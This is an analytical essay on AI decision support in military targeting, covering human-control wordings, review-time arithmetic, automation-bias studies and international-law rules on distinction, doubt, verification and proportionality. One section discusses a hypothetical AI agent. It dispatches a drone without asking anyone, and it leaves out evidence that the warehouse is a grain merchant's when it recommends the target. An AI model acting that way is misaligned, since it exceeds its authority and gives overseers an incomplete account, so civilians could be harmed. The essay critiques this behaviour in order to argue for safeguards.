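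To learn whether AI-assisted strikes harm more or fewer civilians than other strikes, a researcher would need to know which strikes used AI, what the software produced, and who was killed. A fair comparison would also have to match similar strikes, since a planned attack on an empty depot is less dangerous to civilians than a hurried one on a moving car. Without those records, nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes or tell whether a new version of the software has improved on the old one. If Central Command's second answer is accurate, the military may not be able to either.

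Some of the missing information may already exist. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Project Maven, has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied it into each strike file, investigators would at least know where to look. Information about the victims, however, is becoming harder to obtain. AFRICOM has acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026, but DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Repeating the Somalia comparison for the current campaign would require outside counts of the dead.

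## What counts as human control

Admiral Cooper gave an assurance about Iran that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. This can be true even if the person deciding has almost no influence on the result. Governments broadly agree that people should keep some influence over the use of force, but they describe this influence in different words.

### Four formulas

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site, collects the wordings that Australia's allies use for human control. It also reports that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025.

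| Wording | Who uses it | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | 42 states | A person with real influence, not just a formal role | How much influence is enough |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | United States | Weapons designed so that commanders and operators can exercise judgement | What level is appropriate, and at which stage |
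| "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | United Kingdom | Involvement that suits the circumstances | Who decides what the circumstances call for |
| "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | NATO | Careful use, and a person who answers for it | Whether that person could have changed the outcome |

Control requires more than judgement. An officer who thinks hard about a recommendation is exercising judgement, even if she can't check it. According to Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) in *Beyond Killer Robots*, meaningful control would require a person to understand what the system is doing, monitor it in real time, step in if something goes wrong and answer for the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a condition called tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond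 to the person's reasons. For example, if a commander would hold fire on a warehouse after learning that a family had moved in, the system has to change its recommendation when the family appears.

The phrase specifies none of these conditions. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) finds wide agreement that human judgement matters in targeting, but considerable disagreement about what it should look like. As of December 2025, the draft text at the UN talks called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the rival terms instead of choosing one.

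*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) offers a serious defence of the American formula, arguing that direct control is sometimes undesirable. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible without steering. But a launch has an obvious right result that everyone on deck can see at once, whereas after a strike on the warehouse, nobody may ever learn whether it held shells.

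The Cove calls the allied wordings "siblings" and notes that the same law of armed conflict applies under all of them. The wordings differ mainly in the procedures, training and records they imply. In the article's opening scene, an ally's software sends an Australian commander a recommendation scored at 0.94. She has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. She has to ask whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, because published Australian doctrine doesn't specify which applies.

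The formulas in the American directive and the UN draft apply to weapon systems, so they don't cover a register that only scores buildings. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that such software has had little scrutiny because policymakers wrongly assume it preserves human judgement.

### Why approval may not be control

Critics of that presumption argue that to control a strike, a person needs relevant information, time to use it, the competence to interpret it and real power to refuse. They say people who work from a fast register often lack at least one of these, so their approval may be a formality, however seriously they take it.

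Each of the four conditions is reasonable, but some need restating. "Relevant information" has to mean the facts that would change the decision, or access to someone who has examined them. It can't mean all the evidence, since commanders have always relied on summaries. In the warehouse case, the relevant fact could be that the phone was borrowed. The score of 0.82 doesn't show this, and an officer with 90 seconds to read 400 intercepts won't find it either.

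More time helps a reviewer only if there is evidence to examine, so half an hour with only a score is little better than 20 seconds. A competent reviewer must know what an ammunition store looks like and when this software tends to make errors. An experienced gunner may recognise the store but not know the software's weaknesses.

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) calls for safeguards that preserve people's authority to question or override recommendations, particularly when time is short. Authority granted on paper is weak in practice if refusing requires a written explanation and approving takes one click, or if superiors keep asking for more targets. Reviewers should also be able to refuse lawful targets. The law permits attacks on such targets but does not require them, as Shereshevsky (2026) notes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. He imagines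 a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes would approve almost all the additional targets.

Records of refusals could help show whether a review works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the reviewers refuse 10. Even if every refusal is correct, they have caught only a tenth of the errors. But a low refusal rate may be harmless if few nominations are wrong, so someone also has to check a sample of what the reviewers approved.

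The claim that users *often* lack one of the four is harder to establish, because outsiders can seldom observe the work inside a headquarters. They can, however, estimate review time from the number of targets.

### The arithmetic of review time

Suppose that 20 people, as many as in the Army exercise cell that made Maven's reputation, had reviewed all 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours in Iran, working without rest:

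20 reviewers × 1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 28.8 minutes per target

If half the reviewers are asleep at any time, the figure falls to 14.4 minutes. If an analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer must each examine every target, each has 9.6 of the original 28.8 minutes. If one commander must personally approve all 1,000 targets, she has 86 seconds for each, however many staff she has.

Nobody has reported that 20 people reviewed the Iranian targets. A bigger problem is that the calculation counts only the time after the war began, although staff prepare planned targets in advance. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 targets were already on a reviewed list and needed only a five-minute check on the day. Those checks would take 4,500 of the 28,800 available minutes, leaving 24,300 for the 100 new targets. The average would still be 28.8 minutes per target, but reviewers would spend five minutes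 on each listed target and have just over four hours for each new one.

This does not make the reviews adequate. A loaded truck won't stay in place for four hours, so a new target may get only a few minutes of review even when staff have time for more. A planned target may have had many hours of attention, but at Minab the information behind the entry was years out of date. For planned targets, the date someone last examined fresh evidence is more informative than any average.

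### Control before the final approval

Many people who accept the criticism of final approvals reply that humans can exercise control earlier. Kahn thinks "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security, and that armed forces can do more through testing, doctrine and training. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, similarly describes control as spread over a system's whole life, from the decision to invest in it to the evaluation after its use.

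A commander could exercise control by setting a confidence threshold. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 would reject all the weaker leads scoring between those values, and the commander could take a week to decide, using test results. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports of reviews lasting seconds in Gaza were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, the most important human judgement was the choice of those levels.

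However, the person who sets a threshold has never seen the warehouse and cannot allow for a family that moved in that afternoon. Rules of engagement can do more. For example, they can require a new drone pass in the hour before any strike on a building, which gives the final approver information she would otherwise lack. Early control of this kind supports her decision but does not replace it.

Early decisions can also introduce errors that nobody notices later. Greipl gives the example of software that identifies threats by how people walk. If its designers left disabled people out of the training data, it may flag a disabled civilian as a threat, and an approver who shares the designers' assumptions won't object. Testing should catch some of these errors, but Assaad and Dorsey doubt that any dataset can capture a whole battlefield. They also note that operators turned Project Maven from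 video analysis to targeting, so a test of the first use would not have covered the second.

The reply does show that control needn't happen at the final click, but not that anyone exercised it at another stage. A headquarters that relies on this reply should be able to say who set the threshold, what error rate they expected and which tests they had seen.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even a reviewer with time and evidence may defer to the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and warn that people may favour its output even when other information contradicts it (*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

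Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds, with features of the aircraft partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in training, and whether its advice was correct.

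People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But about half the advice was correct, so switching was often right, and these figures measure reliance on AI better than they measure bias.

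In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier sample. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | West Point cadets | Public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
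| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when it was given, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the more useful measure, because nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. Its figures are adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. But the study can't show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, because the cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit and took the test three years after the public did.

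The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's. This probably overstates how often people rejected good advice, because the cadets' total seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the correct advice. That total is 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 AI rounds expected from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine.

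Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A supplier's assurances could similarly influence officers who cannot check them.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found no evidence of automation bias among Israeli military personnel, according to Shereshevsky, who wrote it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The three built a close replica of a real AI targeting system. They ran two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if expected civilian harm was high. More detailed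 information removed the difference. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically follow a system's recommendations. It is weaker evidence that they would catch the system's mistakes, because a person can distrust a recommendation without being able to tell whether it is wrong. It is also unclear whether the added detail helped, because explanations that make people more willing to approve recommendations are an improvement only if those recommendations should be approved.

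In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI labels had no detectable effect, good or bad, on decisions to shoot. They asked 81 Australian officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who might be holding a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips carried correct AI labels, some wrong ones and some none. The cadets seemed to trust what they saw for themselves. With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Its result also applies better to a soldier watching a man with a camera than to an officer reading the label "probable ammunition store", which nobody can check by looking at a roof.

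People seem easier to sway when the evidence is less clear. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random.

### How far lay subjects can stand in for officers

Horowitz and Kahn defended using ordinary adults because they saw no reason to expect trained personnel to approach the aircraft task differently. The West Point results count against that assumption, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Civilian research suggests the same. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four all used experts on tasks that suited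 their work, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. In a short test, trained officers would probably accept bad advice less often than lay subjects do.

A short test may also miss the conditions under which officers are most likely to accept it. Nobody in these experiments had worked a twelve-hour shift or had a superior asking for more targets. The aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time, while a register might be right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 200 sound entries in a row may look less closely at the next one, and ten rounds in a survey can't reproduce that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes an annotation experiment in which 2,784 participants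 were less likely to correct AI errors when doing so took extra work.

The aircraft experiments also differ from many real systems in that participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this as a protection against automation bias. The results may therefore understate the bias in a system that shows its score first. Under the recommended procedure, an analyst assessing the warehouse would watch the drone footage without the label and write down what the building appeared to be before seeing the software's score of 0.82.

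The same work recommends showing a range instead of a single number, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of approvals. The Cove suggests that the operator read out the score, the model's name and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each. It also suggests that the legal officer ask whether the target can be verified without the AI. A checklist can slow a reviewer down, but it can't provide evidence that the system didn't show her. Greipl expects time limits and similar safeguards to help but thinks they probably won't be enough.

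### When an AI agent prepares the decision

That problem grows when software chooses the evidence. An AI agent built on a language model can take a goal in ordinary words, plan the steps, use other software or sensors, examine the results and try again. Davidovic argues that such agents shift judgement away from the person who gives final approval, even if that person has plenty of time and can refuse.

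Suppose a commander asks an agent to find the store supplying the enemy's eastern guns. The agent breaks the request into smaller tasks and decides that night deliveries are a useful sign. It sends a drone over a warehouse without asking anyone. It finds a report that a grain merchant rents the building, but gives it little weight because the same source was wrong last month. It then presents the warehouse as the likely store, with six pieces of supporting evidence and a recommended weapon. The officer reads all six, thinks carefully and approves without ever learning about the merchant.

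Each step illustrates one of the features that concern Davidovic. The agent decided on its own initiative what to collect and when to involve a person. It interpreted conflicting evidence, turned the commander's goal into goals of its own, and used its memory of past events to decide what to trust. These abilities make agents attractive for combining battlefield data, but they also move decisions about what matters from people to software.

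Davidovic compares the person who approves a strike to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi, so she charges an innocent man. Her signature was necessary, but the officer's omission mainly explains the mistake. For Davidovic, human control requires at least that a person's judgement help explain why the target was struck.

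She argues that designing and testing an agent may not give people control over what it later does, because an agent that keeps revising its plan can end up too far from anyone's original intention for that intention to explain the result. She also does not think people could supervise it in real time, because there would be so many steps to follow that the supervisor would need another AI system to interpret the first.

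The prosecutor analogy has a weakness, since human analysts also select and omit evidence, and commanders have always depended on them. But an agent may be harder to question about its selection. A commander can ask an analyst what he left out and why, and the analyst can get into trouble for hiding something. An agent can also give a fluent answer, but that answer may not describe what determined its choice. The argument is therefore most persuasive for agents that decide which evidence people see, and less so for an agent that fetches every record on a building and lets an analyst weigh them.

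It is unclear how far armed forces already use language-model agents in targeting. Davidovic discusses Lattice, a command platform made by Anduril, but finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. The Pentagon's intentions are clearer, since its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Its innovation unit then announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

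Davidovic concludes that some agents cannot justifiably be used to combine data and manage battles where lives are at stake, but she considers a ban unrealistic. She recommends relying less on human approval as a safeguard, testing people and agents together, and limiting how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She wants some rules kept outside the language model, where it can't reinterpret them. One such rule could require the system to show the approver every report of civilian use, including those the agent had discounted. Under that rule, the officer would have seen the merchant's name before deciding.

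## Whether a behavioural score can make someone a lawful target

An officer who learns about the grain merchant in time still has to decide whether the warehouse, or a driver who delivers there, is a lawful target. Additional Protocol I divides people and objects into categories and does not mention scores or probabilities, so a score matters in law only as evidence that the driver or the warehouse belongs in one of those categories.

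### Who and what forces may attack

Article 48 contains the basic duty of distinction. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces, except people who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. Under Article 51, civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 52, an object can be attacked only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

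The Protocol does not define "direct part". In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance under which an act must meet three tests to count. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to inflict death, injury or destruction on protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly, which Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains as "in one step", or be an integral part of a specific operation that does. Its purpose must be to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. A thief who steals army fuel to sell it fails this last test, even if the theft leaves tanks unable to move.

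Armed groups need a separate rule because their members seldom enrol formally or wear uniforms. The ICRC counts people as members only if they have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight qualifies even before their first attack. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and people who smuggle or repair weapons outside specific operations do not qualify.

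| Target | What makes it one | When forces may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Membership of a state's armed forces | At any time during active service |
| Member of an armed group | A continuous combat function | For as long as the function lasts |
| Civilian taking a direct part | A specific act that meets all three tests | During the act, its preparation and the journeys there and back |
| Military objective | A contribution to military action, and an advantage in attacking it | While both conditions hold |

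Forces may not attack anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, or medical and religious staff who keep to their role.

The ICRC accepts that "conclusive behaviour" can reveal a combat function, for example if someone has repeatedly taken a direct part in hostilities for a group. But it rules out judging membership by "abstract affiliation, family ties" or other criteria prone to error or abuse. A model that learns from contacts and shared phones may be relying on such ties.

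The guidance does not bind states, and some reject parts of it. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the views of "a private, international organization" with those of a country that had been fighting continuously for over fifteen years. The US Law of War Manual has a wider test, which covers civilians who "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law. Two members of Congress called that definition a "global outlier".

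A common military objection is that the guidance favours irregular fighters, because an armed group's cook remains a civilian although an army's cook may be attacked as a soldier. Critics also worry about a farmer who fights at night and regains protection each morning. Israel's Supreme Court took a different approach to that problem in 2006. It classed members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians, but held that someone who makes such a group his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts also loses immunity during the short rests between them.

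### The argument that a score never suffices

The argument against relying on a score has four steps:

1. Whether forces may attack a person depends on that person's function or conduct.
2. A score reports only that the person resembles people with that function.
3. Resemblance leaves doubt.
4. In case of doubt, forces must treat the person as a civilian.

If all four are true, a score alone can never justify attacking anyone. This conclusion is nearly right, but most of the steps need qualifying.

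Formal membership in the armed forces is enough to make a regular soldier a lawful target, and a building can qualify through its location, so status does not always depend on function or conduct. These are still facts about the target, and a model can be wrong about them. Even under the wide American test, a behavioural score does not by itself make someone a lawful target, however high it is.

In some systems, but not all, a behavioural score measures only a person's resemblance to a target. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) distinguishes "legally determinative" features from proxies. Legally determinative features are the facts that make someone a target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group in circumstances that amount to direct participation. Proxy features tend to accompany those facts. Frequently changing phones, one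 of the features reported in connection with Lavender, is a proxy because it is not a hostile act. Software that recognised a man loading a mortar would be detecting the conduct itself, although it could still mistake a drainpipe for a mortar.

Wolf points out that a uniform is also a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets for belonging to the army, not for wearing its clothes. In a conventional war between states, the link between uniform and membership is so strong that soldiers can practically ignore the exceptions. Proxies for membership of a hidden group are much weaker, so software has to combine many of them. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows all ten features has a 90% probability of being a target, while for someone who shows nine it may be 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing.

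Those probabilities may also be inaccurate in another place. Wolf imagines software trained where the fighters mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. If an army then uses the software where civilians share the fighters' ethnicity, the software may flag those civilians for their appearance or dress.

### How much doubt the law tolerates

The most disputed step is the one from doubt about a person's status to treating them as a civilian. Under Article 50, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" in case of doubt, but the article doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Article 52 has a narrower presumption for objects, covering those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. A disused warehouse might fall outside it, in which case the Protocol would require the driver to be presumed civilian when in doubt, but not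 necessarily the building.

States do not read the rule as forbidding an attack whenever there is any doubt, which would stop almost every attack. A commentary in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the Lieber Institute's series on the American manual, notes that the United Kingdom applies the presumption only when doubt is substantial. The ICRC guidance, as Leins and Durham quote it in another Lieber Institute post, requires the "level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". That level depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people.

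The US Department of Defense added a presumption of civilian status to its Law of War Manual only in 2023. The 2015 manual denied that customary law contained such a presumption and warned that one could encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The Pentagon's general counsel called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, but added that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government.

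The revised text still allows commanders to attack when they have "some doubt", provided that they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce civilian harm. Good faith means honestly believing that the target is a military objective. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but it forbids attacks based on "mere speculation" and gives the example of a man known only to be of military age.

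Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts object to the word "presumption" in their contribution to the Lieber Institute series. They argue that the treaty rule applies only once a doubt has arisen, whereas under the American wording soldiers must begin by regarding everything around them as civilian. The American starting point seems better for a behavioural register. Software that scores a whole population also scores people nobody had reason to suspect, and an officer who starts from the score may never notice a reason for doubt.

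A manual also needs people to apply it. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm.

A score could therefore, in principle, leave so little doubt that someone is a lawful target that a careful commander could rely on it, much as soldiers rely on uniforms. To show this, an army would need to test the score's error rates on the population it was scoring, using the legal category instead of a looser one such as "affiliated". Nothing published about Lavender meets that standard. When an army uses a register to search a population for hidden members of an armed group, most of the flags can be wrong simply because members are rare, so a high score is a reason to investigate.

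A commander might still treat it as more than that. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that such systems could leave people with little part in legally important decisions. Once the driver's file describes him as a "member", a board may discuss when to attack him without asking what he does.

### What verification requires

Even when a commander has little doubt, Article 57(2)(a)(i) separately requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. An army can therefore decline a particular check that would be too burdensome, though military disadvantage can't excuse a deliberate attack on civilians.

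Wolf considers a check feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Suppose that software flags 1,000 people and an additional check would halve its mistakes. The check would spare 100 people from wrongful classification if 200 of the flags are wrong, but only five if 10 are wrong. The check could therefore be obligatory in the first case and optional in the second, even if it causes the same delay in both, so an army that doesn't know its error rate cannot work out what the law requires of it. Wolf accordingly lists measuring that rate among the possible precautions, and adds that an extremely high rate could make the whole method indiscriminate if the human reviewers fail to correct it.

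Israel's military has argued that what matters is the wider targeting process, in which staff verify targets as they would without AI. Wolf agrees that the usual checks remain essential but thinks the duty also covers the choice of method, features and threshold, and the later step of finding the person. During the Kosovo war in 1999, an air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. Careful legal work on the intended target could not have protected the people inside the embassy.

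The US manual's examples of verification include testing the reliability of the underlying information, consulting no-strike lists, looking at the target again, and reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals. Such a periodic review might have caught the outdated entry at Minab. All of these steps help verify a register entry, but a second look adds little if it uses the same data as the first.

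Suppose that the driver initially has a 20% chance of being a fighter, or odds of one to four. An intelligence report arrives that is four times as likely to exist if he is a fighter as if he is not. The calculation is

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if he is a fighter

The odds rise to one to one, or 50%. A second report of the same strength, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, raises them to four to one, or 80%. But if both reports come from the phone he once borrowed, the chance is still 50%, though an officer who counts them as two separate sources will think it is 80%.

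Staff can check whether a second source is independent by asking whether it would repeat an error in the first. Another intercept from the borrowed phone would repeat it. A soldier who watches the driver unload sacks of grain would not, and the sighting would also show that the cargo was grain rather than shells. A second source needs to help distinguish between the explanations as well as be independent. The drone footage of the night deliveries was independent of the phone, but it didn't show whether the cargo was grain or shells.

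Wolf makes a similar distinction between a reviewer who judges from the software's data whether the result seems right and one who applies a feature that the software has not used. The reported check that a Lavender target was male is a weak example of the second kind of review.

### Whether the user must see low confidence

Although the Protocol has no rule about what a screen must display, there is a good case that Article 57 requires software to show low confidence where it can. If a program has calculated that an identification is weak, passing on that information takes almost no effort and may prevent a wrongful attack. A planner also can't test whether information is reliable if the interface has removed the signs that it isn't.

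The Lieber Institute commentary makes a similar argument about cognitive bias. The US manual presents measures against such bias as an example of precautions that go beyond what the law requires. The commentary argues that if a force knows that a bias leads to misidentified targets and that training can reduce the bias, providing the training is surely part of its legal duty. The same reasoning applies to a display that makes a weak match look strong.

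A score alone can mislead, and officers under pressure may ignore it. Two entries can both score 0.76, one because five independent observations each give weak support and the other because of a single phone. For the second, the warning "depends on one phone, last seen with its owner in March" would be more useful than the score. Leins and Durham ask whether anyone can still meaningfully question automated data, much of which comes from private companies. If nobody can, the law's reliance on the information "available" to a commander creates an incentive to use software that hides doubt, because it makes it easier to believe honestly that a target is lawful.

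### A driver, a medic and a gun battery

The hypothetical driver visits the depot every week and has a score of 0.91. Whether he is a lawful target depends on what he carries and where it goes next.

| What he does | ICRC guidance | US manual's wider test |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers grain | Civilian | Civilian |
| Brings shells from a distant factory to the depot | Civilian | Arguably a target |
| Takes shells from the depot to guns in action | Target during the trip | Target |

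In all three cases, the register could contain the same entry for a truck that visits a depot once a week. Regular visits suggest a job, but they do not show whether it is a combat function. A truckload of shells can be a military objective, and an attack on it can be lawful even if it kills a civilian driver, subject to the rule on proportionality. Tracking the driver home and attacking him there the next day is different. If he is a civilian who took a direct part in hostilities on one trip, he has regained his protection by then, although his score may not have changed. If supplying guns in action is his standing role in the group, he has not regained it. To find out what his role is, someone has to look inside the truck or follow it past the depot.

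The medic is harder for software to classify correctly. A medic who treats thirty fighters a week may have more contact with the group than most fighters do, so a model based on contacts will produce a high score because the medic is doing a protected job. The medic may also really be a member, since armies and armed groups have their own medics. These medics lose protection only if they commit hostile or harmful acts outside their medical role. Even a perfectly accurate membership score would therefore pick out people whom forces are not allowed to attack.

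Article 57 expressly requires attackers to check for special protection. They would need to look for signs of medical work, such as a clinic, patients or a protective emblem, and the register would have to record these as reasons against an attack. The same contacts are even weaker evidence against a civilian doctor who works for no armed force.

When a counter-battery radar locates a gun by tracking its shells, the evidence is the hostile conduct itself. The gun is military by nature, it has just contributed to the fighting, and silencing it would usually offer a definite advantage. Nobody needs to know the crew's names or habits. This is the clearest case in which a machine's output can supply most of what the law requires, so a general ban on relying on machine output would be a mistake.

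Staff must still rule out a friendly gun, allow for the radar's margin of error and consider who else is nearby. They also need to know whether the gun is still there, because a mobile battery may leave within minutes. If software then predicts its next position from past movements, as the Indian army's application did with Pakistani units, the new location is again an inference, and a commander who fires at it without another sighting may hit an empty field or a farmhouse.

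### Whether machines could make the law more objective

Tobias Vestner, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects AI to make the application of these rules more objective. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) argues that present standards, such as "good faith" and the judgement of a "reasonable commander", are vague and leave officers a great deal of discretion. Software needs exact instructions, so a state that uses it has to specify what counts as a military advantage, direct participation or doubt. The state could, for instance, treat 80% certainty as an absence of doubt. Vestner thinks the figure can vary with the situation but can never fall below 50%. If allies share their figures, common standards might follow.

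There are good arguments for this. Two officers who read "some doubt" differently may reach different decisions about the same driver, and neither has to explain where they drew the line. A written threshold would apply the same standard to every case, and a lawyer could challenge it before anyone died. Machines might also recognise protected people whom a frightened soldier would miss. Vestner cites trials in which software identified signs of surrender, such as raised hands or a white flag.

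The approach works less well where the law depends on a person's intent. Vestner concedes that the third test for direct participation, support for one side against the other, is hard to observe because it is closely tied to intent. States might instead infer participation from predefined patterns of behaviour, much as in "signature strikes", which target unidentified people whose activities fit a profile. Vestner expects algorithms either to disregard whether a wounded soldier intends to keep fighting or to infer it from something more visible. Disregarding a legal condition because a sensor can't detect it would change the rule and could remove protection from people who have it now.

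The proposed floor of 50% is also very low. Half of the people at that threshold would be civilians, and a commander could hardly believe honestly that each of them was a fighter. A single figure would also fit badly with the US manual, which rejects any fixed standard of proof and makes the answer depend on time, risk and expected advantage. Different thresholds for different situations would fit better, but someone would still have to decide how much risk civilians should bear in each.

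A shared certainty threshold would give allied armies a common standard only if they also defined the labels in the same way. Two armies could both require 80% certainty that a man is a "member" and still attack different people, if one limits the label to those with a continuous combat function and the other does not.

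## Proportionality and precautions when targets are produced quickly

Suppose a soldier has looked inside the trucks and the warehouse does hold shells. The warehouse is then a lawful target, but shelling it may still be unlawful because of the expected harm to civilians nearby. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I classes a disproportionate attack as indiscriminate, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on attacks to refrain from launching one. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, found that state practice has made the proportionality rule customary law, both in wars between states and in wars involving armed groups.

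### What the rule compares

An attack breaks the rule if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Expected harm covers deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of them. Lawyers disagree about what else counts. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, reports on a 2016 meeting at which experts debated mental harm, displacement, economic losses and "reverberating effects", such as deaths in a clinic after a shell cuts its power. Adams (2017) argues that wounded enemy fighters do not count. Anyone estimating expected harm has to decide whether to include each of these.

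The military advantage must be specific and closely tied to the attack. Destroying shells that would have reached the enemy's eastern guns this week qualifies, but hoping to impress voters at home does not.

The treaty does not define "excessive". Gisel quotes an Israeli military manual which accepts that there is no set formula and that it is a matter of degree. The ICRC's 1987 commentary adds that when there is reason to hesitate, civilian interests should prevail. According to Vestner, the ICRC has also suggested an absolute limit on civilian losses, which critics call a misreading of the text.

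The usual test is what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. Hindsight does not count, so the number of people a strike kills does not by itself determine whether it was lawful. A register changes what information is available. If it contains a report that a family has moved into the house next door to the target, a commander who could have opened that report in a few seconds can hardly claim ignorance of it.

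### What software can estimate

Software can help most with estimating civilian harm. Armed forces already use collateral damage estimation, which, according to Vestner, generally has five levels of analysis and can estimate the number of likely civilian casualties. One American program estimates how many non-combatants are in an area and infers their demographics from the types of vehicles there. Other programs simulate a weapon's effects many times, and US agencies are developing three-dimensional models of objects with realistic physical properties.

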